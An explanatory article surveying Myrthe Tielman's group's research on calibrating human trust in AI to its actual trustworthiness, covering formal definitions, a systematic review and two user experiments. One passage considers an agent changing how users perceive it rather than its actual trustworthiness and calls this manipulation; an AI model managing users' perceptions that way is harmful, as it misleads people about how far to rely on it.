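# Myrthe Tielman's research on appropriate trust in AI systems

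## The claim that trust should match trustworthiness

Trust in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is appropriate when it matches how trustworthy the system is. Myrthe Tielman, a computer scientist and assistant professor at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, studies how to bring about such trust. She works mainly with Catholijn Jonker, a professor at TU Delft, and with Siddharth Mehrotra and Carolina Centeio Jorge, whose doctoral work she helped to supervise. Her own doctorate was on a virtual coach for people in therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, and she then spent two years on formal ways to represent human norms and values. On her TU Delft profile page, *Myrthe Tielman*, she writes, "In my ideal world, we will have AI assistants which inspire appropriate trust". A shorter TU Delft page, *Dr. Myrthe Tielman*, describes her subject as mutual trust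 and understanding between humans and AI. The trust is mutual because the group also studies how far a machine should trust a person.

### Why more trust is not always better

Suppose a driver must decide whether to let a car's automated system take over on a wet motorway. Trust is the driver's belief about how well the system drives. Reliance is the observable act of letting it drive or keeping the wheel. Trustworthiness is how well the system would actually drive in that rain, regardless of what the driver believes. A driver who overestimates the system over-trusts it and may crash. Under-trust is the opposite error, and it leaves the driver doing tiring work that the system would have done well.

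In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) treat trust as a subjective belief and reliance as observable behaviour. The two often go together, but an exhausted driver may hand over the wheel to a driving system they doubt, and a researcher who only counts handovers would mistake that for trust. The paper also separates appropriate trust, a state that either holds or does not in a given situation, from trust calibration, the process that moves a person towards it.

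Designers want people to trust what they build, and research on raising trust in computer systems goes back about five decades (Mehrotra, 2024, *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*). But because systems fail, extra trust harms people whose trust was already right, even though it helps those who had too little. Over-trust tends to produce misuse, where people rely on a system in situations it cannot handle, and under-trust tends to produce disuse, where they don't use a good system.

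Engineers met both problems long before modern AI. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) traces the research back to the 1980s, when users of computer-based decision aids often followed advice that was clearly wrong. In 1987 Muir proposed a model of how trust between people and machines develops, as a basis for calibrating users' trust in such aids. In 1994 Lee and Moray studied how trust and self-confidence relate to the use of automation, and described calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can do. That same year Bauhs and Cooke found that information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, an early sign that people can judge a system more accurately without changing their behaviour. Much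 of the field's vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 article on use, misuse, disuse and abuse.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) is the most influential statement of this claim. Its examples of over-trust are pilots who failed to take manual control while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours with a faulty navigation system before it ran aground. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when complexity and unforeseen situations make a complete understanding of the machine impractical. Better understanding is therefore only part of a remedy, because people will use trust as a shortcut whether or not anyone designs for it.

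### The 2021 formalization

"Match" is an intuitive word, and Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, a workshop paper by the four Delft researchers, tried to pin it down. For a human *h* and an artificial agent *a*, they write the human's trust as

T(h, a) = Bₕ(TWₐ(h))

Here TWₐ(h) is the agent's trustworthiness with respect to that human, and Bₕ is what the human believes about it. Trust is thus a belief that can be false. Trust also concerns a particular task in a particular environment, so a system may deserve trust to drive on a dry motorway but not in snow.

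The *h* inside the brackets makes trustworthiness relative to the person who trusts. Mehrotra's dissertation explains why with the example of a babysitter, Bob. Bob and Alice both think that children should go to bed at eight, but Charlie's children go to bed at six. Bob may therefore be a better sitter for Alice than for Charlie, although he is equally skilled in both houses. Charlie has also had a bad experience with Bob, and Mehrotra lists perceptions among the things that shape Bob's trustworthiness, which takes the example too far. If Charlie's perception helped determine how trustworthy Bob is, Charlie could hardly be wrong about him, and over-trust and under-trust would lose their meaning. The definition works only if trustworthiness can differ between trusters without depending on what any of them thinks of the trustee.

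With that reading, trust is appropriate when belief and fact agree:

Bₕ(TWₐ(h)) = TWₐ(h)

The human over-trusts the agent if the left side is greater and under-trusts it if the left side is smaller. These inequalities come from the dissertation. The 2021 versions compared the agent's belief about its own trustworthiness with its belief about the human's trustworthiness. Neither side included the human's trust, so only the dissertation's version fits the definition.

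The equation shows what a study of appropriate trust must compare, but not how to compare it. A study would need to put beliefs about trustworthiness and actual trustworthiness on a common scale, and Centeio Jorge and colleagues concede that a criterion for the right level of belief is hard to formalize and to measure. They also leave open how people form such beliefs. Mehrotra adds that actual trustworthiness depends partly on future actions and hidden motives, which nobody can inspect when deciding whether to trust.

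The formalization also runs in the other direction. Consider a car that a human normally drives on the system's instructions, with the system taking over when it recognizes danger. To know when to step in, the system needs an estimate of the human's trustworthiness: whether this driver can handle the road, and whether this driver will do as instructed. That estimate, Bₐ(TWₕ(a)), is the agent's trust in the human, and it too should match the facts. A driver who thinks little of the system will probably ignore its instructions, so the system also needs some idea of how far the driver trusts it. This gives a belief about a belief:

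Bₐ(Bₕ(TWₐ(h)))

Appropriate trust between a human and an agent has four conditions: the agent trusts the human appropriately, the human trusts the agent appropriately, and each has a view on whether the other's trust is appropriate. The 2021 paper focuses on the agent's trust and the agent's view of the human's trust, because designers can program an agent's beliefs directly but not a person's.

An agent that knows its own trustworthiness and sees that the driver rates it too low can start to give reasons for its instructions. Centeio Jorge and colleagues say that such an agent could alter its trustworthiness "or simply how it lets the human perceive it". The second option needs a limit that the paper does not spell out. Changing how people see a system is manipulation unless it brings their belief closer to the truth, so an agent that overestimates its own trustworthiness would mislead people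 even while trying to calibrate their trust.

Later work by members of the group keeps the core claim but makes it depend more on context. *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork* argues that no existing trust model suits every context. In the propositions accompanying *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), Centeio Jorge states that high mutual trust helps a human-machine team only when it is appropriate. Centeio Jorge also proposes that an agent's trust in a person affects that person's trust in the agent, which would make the two directions of trust hard to study separately.

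### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The group took the components of trustworthiness from a 1995 model of trust in organizations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone perform well in a domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the truster, apart from any selfish motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Ability is a property of the trusted party alone, but benevolence and integrity depend on both parties, which is why the brackets include *h*.

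Centeio Jorge and colleagues combine the three in a weighted sum. An agent's trust in a human is then

Bₐ(TWₕ(a)) = w₁ · Bₐ(ability) + w₂ · Bₐ(benevolence) + w₃ · Bₐ(integrity)

They give no values for the weights. A sum also lets strength in one quality make up for weakness in another, which is doubtful for tasks such as driving, where goodwill cannot make up for being unable to see the road.

Each term needs its own estimate. For ability, the authors rely on existing methods that add up task successes, errors and skills. For benevolence, they found only one computational model, by Urbano and colleagues. It gives equal weight to the trend in one party's helpful actions towards the other and the value of their past agreements, and it requires at least two past interactions between them. The authors also doubt that benevolence grows between people and machines as it does between people.

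The paper proposes its own definition of integrity as similarity of values, meaning that the human and the agent rank their values in a similar order. The agent compares its own ranking with what it believes the human's to be, and the closer the two are, the more integrity it ascribes to the human. When it has no information about a person's values, it uses their reputation, which is the average of what other agents report.

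This definition is convenient because a questionnaire can produce a ranking of values, but it differs from Mayer and colleagues' definition. A patient can accept the principles of a doctor who ranks ambition far higher than the patient does, and an agent can share someone's priorities but fail to act on them. The definition also has the awkward consequence that a car that prioritizes speed as much as a reckless driver does would gain integrity in relation to that driver. In the paper's driving example, the human and the car both aim to comply with the ethics of society, but the formula for integrity has no term for this aim.

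Despite these difficulties, the model broadens the question of appropriate trust beyond ability. The group's later review found that most definitions cover only ability, but a highly competent system can serve aims its user would reject.

### An early study of shared values

If integrity is value similarity, people should place more trust in agents whose values resemble their own. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) tested this in *More Similar Values, More Trust?* with 89 people aged 22 to 32, recruited through university mailing lists. Each participant filled in the Schwartz Portrait Value Questionnaire, a standard survey that covers ten values such as security, benevolence and stimulation. The researchers ranked the ten values for each person and split the ranking into five pairs. They then built five chatbot agents per participant, one for each pair. The first agent promoted that person's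 two highest values, the second promoted the values ranked third and fourth, and so on.

Participants imagined that they were about to enter a building to rescue a hostage. The agents appeared one at a time, in random order. All reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, so the factual advice was constant. Each agent then added sentences expressing its two values. For instance, an agent that promoted security and self-direction told the participant to follow protocol and hand the kidnapper to the police, but left the choice of equipment open. After each agent, participants rated how similar its values were to their own and how far they trusted it.

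Ratings of perceived similarity and trust rose together, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.46, where 0 means no association and 1 means identical ordering. In a simple regression, perceived similarity accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in trust, with a typical error of nearly one point on a five-point scale. When choosing an agent to take into the building, more than 72 per cent of participants picked the one they had ranked highest on similarity and trust. Of the 55 who explained their choice, 42 per cent cited common values and 23 per cent cited balanced advice.

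The experimental manipulation, however, failed. Participants rated the second agent as more similar to themselves than the first, which the researchers had built to be the closest match. Mehrotra examined why in the dissertation. Among people who preferred the second agent, the first had mostly promoted self-direction, universalism and achievement, while the second had mostly promoted stimulation, benevolence and security. Security matters more than universalism in a hostage rescue, so a general ranking of values may be a poor guide to which ones matter in a given situation. Participants may also have read different values into the advice than its writers intended, since the writers had needed three rounds to agree on each text.

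The failure leaves the study with much weaker evidence that similarity causes trust. The researchers dropped the five-way grouping and correlated two ratings that the same person had given within minutes of each other. Someone who liked an agent's advice might have scored it high on both, and Mehrotra acknowledges that consistent judgments about the suggestions could produce the correlation. The ratings also weren't independent, since each person supplied up to five. The correlations of similarity with benevolence (0.47) and with willingness to rely on the agent (0.37) are based on 436 ratings from 89 people. The group regards its hypothesis, that similarity increases trust, as partially supported. That seems about right if it means only that the two are associated, but generous as a claim about cause.

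Simulations by other researchers offer similar but inconclusive evidence. In *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025), pairs of language-model agents with more similar values tended to give each other higher trust scores. This result describes what language models write and is only indirect evidence about people. The simulations in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) suggest that the relation depends on circumstances. A mismatch in values lowered trust mainly when the risk was high. When human and robot were both extremely risk-averse, trust stayed low despite their matching values, because the robot's caution earned little in the short run and seemed excessive.

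Even a clean result in the hostage study would have shown only that people trusted some agents more than others. The task had no right answer and no outcome, so it provided no way to tell whether an agent deserved a trust score of four or two. Under the 2021 definition, similar values are part of what makes an agent trustworthy, so trusting a similar agent more could count as appropriate. But trust in this study was associated with the similarity participants perceived, which differed from the similarity the researchers had built in. If the agents did convey their intended values, some participants trusted the wrong one.

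The dissertation chapter advises designers to build agents that show human values because people will trust them more. This advice needs care, since people would easily over-trust a system that displayed their values but performed badly. The group's later experiment on integrity used a task with correct answers, which is necessary for testing whether trust matches trustworthiness.

### Is matching the right goal?

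John D. Lee, co-author of the 2004 review with See, and Erin Chiou have since questioned calibration as a goal. They argue that research on calibration neglects the relationship between people and increasingly capable automation, as well as outcomes of the whole system such as cooperation and resilience. They think designers should make automation responsive to the people who work with it, in order to support a continuing process of trusting rather than to maximize or calibrate trust. They analyse that process through the situation in which a decision arises, the signs each side reads in the other, the sequence of their interactions and the strategies they adopt. On this view, the car's ability to detect hesitation and adjust matters more for the driver on the wet motorway than the accuracy of the driver's belief about the car that night.

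In their 2024 review, Mehrotra and colleagues largely agree, but add that responsive automation will first require research on human values, social norms and conflicts, and ways to build these into AI systems. They concede more than they rebut, though the group's own formalization supports a better reply. An agent that estimates how much a person trusts it and changes its behaviour in response is already responsive in something like Chiou and Lee's sense. Responsiveness also needs a standard, because a system that adapts skilfully to its user could win far more trust than it has earned, and only a comparison with its actual trustworthiness would reveal that.

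The remaining part of the objection is about time. The 2021 equations describe a match at one moment, but trust and trustworthiness both change as person and machine adapt to each other. In a later paper, *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica R. Lee observe that capable, interactive AI has called into question the older picture of a reliable machine doing a well-defined task under a human supervisor. A fixed level of trustworthiness is easiest to define in that older setting.

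Toreini and colleagues ask whether people who say they trust an AI system trust the system itself or the people and organizations behind it. Most users cannot judge a system's ability or benevolence themselves, and Toreini and colleagues suggest that they do so indirectly, by judging its developer. Mehrotra and colleagues agree and say that this trust in the developer is unexplored. They recommend that researchers study how transparent the development process is, what record the manufacturer has, and how much responsibility it takes for what its systems do.

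The 2021 notation can partly account for this, because the trusted party can be a company. But it describes pairs, and a driver with an automated car deals with at least two other parties, the car and its manufacturer. The driver may judge the car's braking correctly but misjudge the firm, which can change the software overnight. The difficulty is greatest for benevolence and integrity, because motives and principles are easier to ascribe to a manufacturer than to a lane-keeping system. The two qualities that the group wants to add to ability may therefore often belong to someone other than the machine.

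## A systematic review of 65 papers on appropriate trust

Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed a decade of work on people's trust in AI, automation and robots to find out how other researchers define, measure and try to bring about appropriate trust. The preprint came out in November 2023 and the journal version a year later.

They began by reading 50 papers from four computer science conferences to collect the terms researchers use for appropriate trust, such as "calibrated trust", "warranted trust" and "optimal trust". On 15 June 2022 they searched two large databases for these terms and got 1,697 articles published since 2012. They kept English-language, peer-reviewed work that involved people and gave the concept a definition and something to measure, which left 169 articles. Two team members then read all 169 independently. They dropped literature reviews and articles that called for appropriate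 trust without defining, measuring or modelling it, and 65 remained.

The search ended a few months before ChatGPT popularized chatbots, so the review mostly covers research on earlier systems. Participants in the experiments typically rode in a partly automated car, accepted or rejected a program's prediction, or worked with a robot on a military reconnaissance task.

The 65 papers define appropriate trust in different ways. Some define it as a match between a system's perceived and actual performance. Others define it through beliefs about trustworthiness, as the Delft group does, or equate it with a score, such as the share of final decisions that were correct. A quarter of the papers offer new definitions, often without relating them to earlier ones.

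### Beliefs, intentions and actions

Mehrotra and colleagues sort the competing terms using a distinction from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Beliefs are how a person sees the world and the other agents in it, intentions are what the person has chosen to do, and actions are what the person does. Each of these may or may not match a system's actual trustworthiness.

Appropriate trust is a belief about a system that matches its trustworthiness, and calibrated trust is appropriate trust reached through repeated interactions. Trust is well placed when the intention to rely on a system matches its trustworthiness, and justified when the action does. Warranted trust must also be caused by the system's trustworthiness. For example, if a shopper trusts an online shop because of its polished design and the shop happens to be trustworthy, that trust is appropriate but not warranted, because the shopper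 would also have trusted a fraudulent shop with an equally polished design.

The review's main example is Mary, who doubts the accuracy of her GPS even though it works well. She decides to use it on a drive to an unfamiliar place, because some guidance is better than none. Her belief is too pessimistic, so her trust is not appropriate, but her intention is well placed. If she follows the GPS to the end, her trust is also justified, even though she still doubts its accuracy. If she instead recognizes a landmark halfway, remembers the route and switches the GPS off because she thinks it is bad, her intention was still well placed, but her action no longer fits the quality of the GPS.

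In the first ending, as with the exhausted driver, Mary's reliance hides her low opinion of the system. The second ending shows a gap in the mapping, which compares her action only with the GPS. Once Mary remembers the route, she may lose nothing by switching the GPS off, so whether she should rely on it depends on what she can do without it as well as on how good it is.

The labels can also be confusing. "Justified" usually describes a belief held for good reasons, but in the review it describes an act that suits the facts, whatever the reasons for it. Mehrotra and colleagues also first group warranted trust with beliefs but later describe it as built around intentions.

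### How researchers measure appropriate trust

Nearly 40 per cent of the papers measured trust by asking people about it, about 26 per cent by observing behaviour, and nearly 20 per cent in both ways. The other 14 per cent presented theories or frameworks and did not measure trust in a user study.

Studies that rely on self-report usually vary how good the system is and check whether people's trust ratings follow. Chen and colleagues gave participants systems that were 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable, while De Visser and colleagues lowered one system's reliability in steps from 100 per cent to zero. If ratings fall as reliability falls, trust is at least moving in the right direction, but it may still be at the wrong level. Someone who barely trusts a nearly perfect system and trusts a perfect one slightly more still under-trusts both. A rating of five out of seven doesn't correspond to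 any particular reliability. The group had already encountered this lack of a common scale in 2021.

The review adopts Miller's criteria for measuring trust, which require a study to vary the system's trustworthiness and to know or at least estimate its level. If an explanation raises people's trust in a system that is always 80 per cent reliable, researchers can't tell whether it helped people judge the system or would have raised their trust in any system. To find out, they also need to see how trust changes when the system is less reliable.

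Studies of behaviour most often count agreement:

appropriate trust = (correct advice followed + wrong advice rejected) / all advice given

This score is easy to calculate, but it can reward people for not thinking. If an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases, a person who accepts every answer scores 90 per cent. A more careful person who catches five of the ten errors but also rejects ten correct answers scores 85 per cent, even though only this person shows any ability to tell good advice from bad. When every question has two possible answers, the score is the accuracy of the final decisions, so it also mixes trust with skill at the task.

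Other behavioural studies count how often people switch from their own answer to the system's, or compare the number of tasks people delegate with the calculated best number. All of these measure reliance, and Mary's case shows why reliance is a poor measure of belief. Zhang and colleagues recorded both ratings and reliance in one study and found that they diverged.

Mehrotra and colleagues therefore recommend combining validated questionnaires with behavioural measures. They also propose measuring personality, past experience, social norms and cultural values, which may help explain why some groups trust AI more than others. People in Brazil, India, China and South Africa, for example, report more trust in AI than people in Finland and Japan. But measuring these causes of trust would not show which group's trust better matches how trustworthy the AI is.

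Newer measures are better at identifying people who follow advice blindly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Ten used two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which require participants to answer alone before they see the advice. Relative AI reliance measures how often people switch to the advice when they were wrong and it was right. Relative self-reliance measures how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the advice was wrong. Both measures exclude cases in which the person and the system agreed from the start, because these don't show how the person weighs advice. Someone who always follows the advice gets a perfect score on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance.

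This is a clear improvement for the study of reliance, but it does not address the Delft group's own concept of appropriate trust. Raees and Papangelis want to separate appropriate reliance from trust, since people can report high trust in a system without being able to tell its good advice from its bad, and can tell the difference without reporting high trust. Good scores on both measures would not show what someone believes about the system.

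All these counts require answers that are right or wrong. Mehrotra and colleagues found no paper that explained how to calculate appropriate trust for an estimate such as a house price. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes an established measure of reliance for such tasks, called the weight of advice. It measures how far people move their own estimate towards the system's. To judge whether a large move was appropriate, a researcher would still need to know whose estimate was better.

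### Four approaches and their mixed results

About 52 per cent of the 65 papers relied on transparency, which means telling people more about what a system can and cannot do. Sixteen used explanations of how the system works, and 12 used confidence scores, which state how likely the system is to be right. Most of the papers on transparency reported that it made trust more appropriate. In a more unusual method, a driving simulator released a lemon scent when the car became less reliable and a lavender scent when it became more reliable.

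Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave reason to doubt this. They noticed that the AI in earlier experiments on explanations was usually much better at the task than the participants. In work by Lai and colleagues on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, people with AI help 74.6 per cent, and the AI alone 87 per cent. The help seemed to work, but participants would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

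Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Across their studies, 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. On all three tasks, people with AI advice outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Explanations added no significant benefit over showing only the AI's confidence. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, because people became more willing to accept its advice in both cases.

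Bansal and colleagues also tried adaptive explanations, which covered only the AI's own answer when it was confident and the alternative as well when it was not. Mehrotra and colleagues call this method effective for calibrating trust, which is too generous, because Bansal and colleagues found no significant improvement in performance over other explanations and only suggestive evidence that agreement with the AI shifted in the right direction. The review also lists their study among those in which explanations made trust more appropriate, just before it cites the finding that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong.

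In a further 21 per cent of the papers, researchers tried to influence how users think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people form a general impression of whether the AI is competent instead of studying each explanation. To interrupt this habit, they used cognitive forcing, a method from medicine that makes people stop and think when making a decision. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or commit to their own answer first.

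The three forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with immediate explanations, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so forcing may be least helpful to the people most inclined to accept advice without checking it.

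Mehrotra and colleagues add that people in the forcing conditions did worse than the AI alone. This matters to an organization deciding whether to keep a person in the loop, but it is weak evidence against forcing as a way to improve judgment. When an AI is much better than its users, they get the highest accuracy by accepting all its answers, and making them more selective can lead them to reject correct answers as well as wrong ones.

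Other studies of perception made the machine look or act more human. Jensen and colleagues found that participants saw a more human-like system as more benevolent but did not behave differently towards it. In an early study, de Visser and colleagues found that people's compliance matched the machine's reliability more closely when it was more human-like, but in later work they found more trust without better calibration. Training users was more promising, especially when it stressed a system's shortcomings.

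Twelve papers offered models or guidelines. Liao and Sundar, for example, described how a system should communicate cues to its trustworthiness. Most companies' guidelines focus on building trust, and the review found only one, from Google, that gave advice on calibrating it. Models and guidelines can help researchers decide what to test, but they are not evidence that a method works.

The remaining 14 per cent of the papers studied over-trust, under-trust and distrust directly and intervened at moments when they matter. One such moment is when a self-driving car detects a pedestrian, because the passenger can compare what the car does with what they expected. In a game with several advisers, Collins and Juvina found that players who urgently needed someone to trust sometimes abandoned advisers they had trusted and turned to ones they had distrusted. Trust also decayed when players got no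 evidence for or against it. These findings suggest that a person's trust can change even if the system stays the same, which a single questionnaire would miss.

Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that transparency and attention to human thinking affected how appropriate trust was but did not improve the joint performance of people and AI. They counted and described results without pooling them statistically, so the review can't show how large any effect was.

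### Evidence since the review

Haag's meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), pooled 33 studies from 27 articles to estimate the size of this effect. People who received AI advice with an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate difference. They did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received the same kind of advice without an explanation. That difference fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant once Haag removed the studies with a high risk of bias. No type of explanation reliably improved performance more than the others.

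Haag analyzed accuracy in classification tasks, which does not directly measure trust. The small average effect could also mean either that explanations do little, or that they may help when the AI is right and do about as much harm when it is wrong, as Bansal and colleagues found.

Recent experiments at least partly support the second account. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from language models made people rely on an AI more, but much of the increase came when the AI was wrong, and accuracy hardly changed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0 per cent of the time on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after seeing its explanation, although their confidence had risen.

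Explanations had a more favourable effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), raising appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But there was no sign that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. Appropriate reliance can rise simply because people accept more advice from a system that is usually right.

There is better evidence for forcing people to engage. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance, and common types of explanation and displays of uncertainty among those that had no effect. Their findings on transparency are less encouraging than the Delft review's, but they come from only 22 experiments, 20 of them with novices. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reached a similar view from 35 studies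 of people's tendency to over-rely on automated advice. They found that explanations often fail to improve decisions and can reinforce misplaced trust when they are too technical or too simple. They recommend designs that get people to check the advice themselves.

### Faults in the field and limits of the review

Many of the weaknesses that Mehrotra and colleagues identify stem from missing or unclear definitions. Of the articles whose full text they sought, 312 (about three quarters) did not define appropriate trust or any related concept. Mehrotra and colleagues ask researchers to state a definition and to stop using terms such as "appropriate trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably.

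They also object that most definitions focus on ability, although in their own summary table 38 per cent of papers equate appropriate trust with a correct view of a system's ability. Benevolence and integrity receive far less attention. The group recommends starting with integrity, because Mayer and colleagues proposed that it affects trust most early in a relationship, before benevolence has had time to show.

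Experimental tasks are another weak point. Trust involves being vulnerable, so a participant with nothing to lose may not be trusting at all. About 78 per cent of the 46 user studies included some risk, but it usually involved points or a pay bonus. Only one task, dismantling vehicle batteries alongside a robot, was physically risky. About two thirds of the studies recruited people without expertise in the task, and a third measured trust only once.

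Under-trust also gets too little attention. About 45 per cent of the papers with a user study focused on detecting over-trust. This can distort results because an intervention that made people reject all AI advice would eliminate overreliance and look like a complete success in a study that measured only overreliance.

The authors acknowledge that their search covered only English-language work up to June 2022 and may have missed relevant studies. They also note that their mapping of beliefs, intentions and actions is one of many possible frameworks and that nobody has tested it empirically. A test would have to measure all three in the same people as the system's trustworthiness changed, but even the papers that combined questionnaires with behavioural measures generally left out intentions.

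## An experiment with explanations that express integrity

The review urges researchers to begin with integrity, as the group had already done in an experiment. *Building Appropriate Trust in AI*, a conference poster by Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2023), presented the first results, and the full article by Mehrotra and colleagues followed in January 2024. Participants estimated the calories in pictures of food with help from an AI assistant, which explained each of its answers. Unlike the task in the hostage study, this one had correct answers. The researchers varied whether the explanations invoked honesty, transparency or fairness. They left out promise-keeping and consistency, which people also associate with integrity, because an assistant can show these only over a longer period.

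### Fifteen dishes and four explanations

The researchers recruited 182 people through a university mailing list and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They excluded 19 who failed attention checks and three who made the same choice throughout and finished in eight minutes. The remaining 160, whose average age was 23.6, formed four groups of 40.

Each round began with a picture of a dish from somewhere in the world. Participants rated their confidence and guessed which of four calorie counts was correct. They then saw the assistant's guess, the ingredients it had recognized and an explanation. They ticked a box if they thought the assistant could estimate the calories better than they could, and chose whether to submit its answer or their own. After rating their comfort with the decision and the helpfulness of the explanation, they saw the correct answer and could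 adjust a "trust meter", which ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50.

Participants gained ten points for a correct final answer and lost ten for a wrong one. The three highest scorers qualified for a €15 voucher, so participants had a little to lose. The assistant used a commercial food-recognition model. In every group, it was right in 11 of the 15 rounds and wrong in rounds 5, 8, 12 and 13.

The article prints a sample of each explanation for a plate of curry. In all four, the assistant estimates about 738 calories and picks the 750 option. The baseline explanation gives only the source of the nutrition data, the total and the answer. In the honesty explanation, the assistant says that honesty is important, expresses doubt about one circled item, for which it had little training data, and puts its overall confidence at 62.5 per cent. The transparency explanation comes with a visual comparison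 and describes how the assistant matched the picture to a similar dish in its training data. The fairness explanation is about possible bias. The people who labelled the ingredients were all Westerners, none was listed as a chef, and they had identified the circled item as bay leaf, fish, meat, chicken or beef.

These texts don't isolate the three principles. The honesty and fairness samples express doubt about the same item with the same level of confidence, and differ mainly in the reason for the doubt. "Fairness" here means openness about bias, and the assistant in that group didn't treat anyone more fairly than the other assistants did. *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust* (2022), which uses the calorie task as an example, describes the explanations as hand-crafted. The wording of all four samples also differs between the poster and the article, which is awkward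 because the study depends on wording.

### From three comparisons to five categories

The 2021 definition compares a belief about trustworthiness with the facts but provides no common scale for the two. This study avoids the problem by asking only which of the two parties is better, the person or the assistant. The tick box records whom the person believes to be better. The distance of each guess from the correct answer shows who was better in that round, and the final choice shows whom the person relied on. Over-trust, for instance, requires all three of these conditions:

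[T(h, a) > Bₕ(TWₕ)] and [TWₕ > TWₐ] and [choice = agent]

The first condition is that the human *h* trusts the agent *a* more than they believe in their own trustworthiness. The second is that the human was in fact closer to the answer, and the third is that the human chose the agent anyway. The other combinations produce the remaining categories:

| Believes is better | Chooses | Person was closer | Assistant was closer | Tie |
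|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Assistant | Over-trust | Appropriate trust | Appropriate trust |
| Self | Self | Appropriate trust | Under-trust | Appropriate trust |
| Assistant | Self | Inconsistency, good outcome | Inconsistency, bad outcome | Inconsistency, good outcome |
| Self | Assistant | Inconsistency, bad outcome | Inconsistency, good outcome | Inconsistency, good outcome |

Suppose the options are 25, 66, 97 and 143 calories, and 97 is correct. The participant guesses 66 and the assistant guesses 143. The participant is off by 31 and the assistant by 46, so the participant counts as more trustworthy in this round. If the participant thinks the assistant is better and submits its answer, they over-trust it. If they think they are better and submit their own answer, their trust is appropriate. If they think the assistant is better but submit their own answer, they act inconsistently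 but the outcome is good. If they think they are better but submit the assistant's answer, they act inconsistently and the outcome is bad. Under-trust is impossible here because it requires the assistant to be closer.

The article uses these numbers to show how it measures trustworthiness, but in this example the measure does not match the points at stake. Both guesses are wrong, so the participant loses ten points either way. The "good outcome" is good only because the submitted answer is closer to the correct one.

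When the participant and the assistant guess the same number, the choice between them cannot affect the score, but the round still counts as appropriate trust or as inconsistency, depending on whether the choice matches the tick box. The article doesn't report how many rounds were ties. It also treats an empty box as a sign that the participant believes they are better than the assistant, although they might have left it empty because they saw no difference or forgot about it.

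### What the explanations changed

The table gives the share of rounds in each category. The last row is the sum of appropriate trust and inconsistency with a good outcome, which does not appear in the article.

| Share of rounds (%) | Baseline | Honesty | Transparency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | 41.8 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 55.2 |
| Inconsistency, good outcome | 32.7 | 28.5 | 30.2 | 21.8 |
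| Inconsistency, bad outcome | 7.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Under-trust | 12.3 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Over-trust | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Better or equal party chosen | 74.5 | 71.8 | 71.2 | 77.0 |

The main finding is that participants had appropriate trust more often with the fairness explanations. In a regression that allowed for differences between individuals, the coefficient for fairness was 0.591 (p < .001), so the odds of appropriate trust were about 1.8 times as high as at baseline. The honesty and transparency explanations made no significant difference.

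The article overstates how strongly the explanations and the categories are related. It reports a chi-square of 55.11 and a Cramér's V, a measure of association between 0 and 1, of 0.30. With 2,400 rounds, the standard formula gives a V of 0.09. In the regression, the type of explanation and the assistant's current and previous answers together account for about 2 per cent of the variance in appropriate trust (a marginal R-squared of 0.021). A rise of 13 percentage points would still be worth having, but whether someone's trust was appropriate in a given round depended mostly on other things.

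The honesty explanations affected subjective trust instead. The article reports that they raised the trust meter by 7.84 points out of 100 (p = .015), although the assistant was equally accurate in every group. That figure applies only to rounds in which the assistant was wrong, because the model also includes an interaction of −4.63 between honesty and a correct answer. When the assistant was right, the estimated increase was 3.21 points. The average across the four wrong and eleven right rounds is about 4.4 points, which is again not a figure given in the article.

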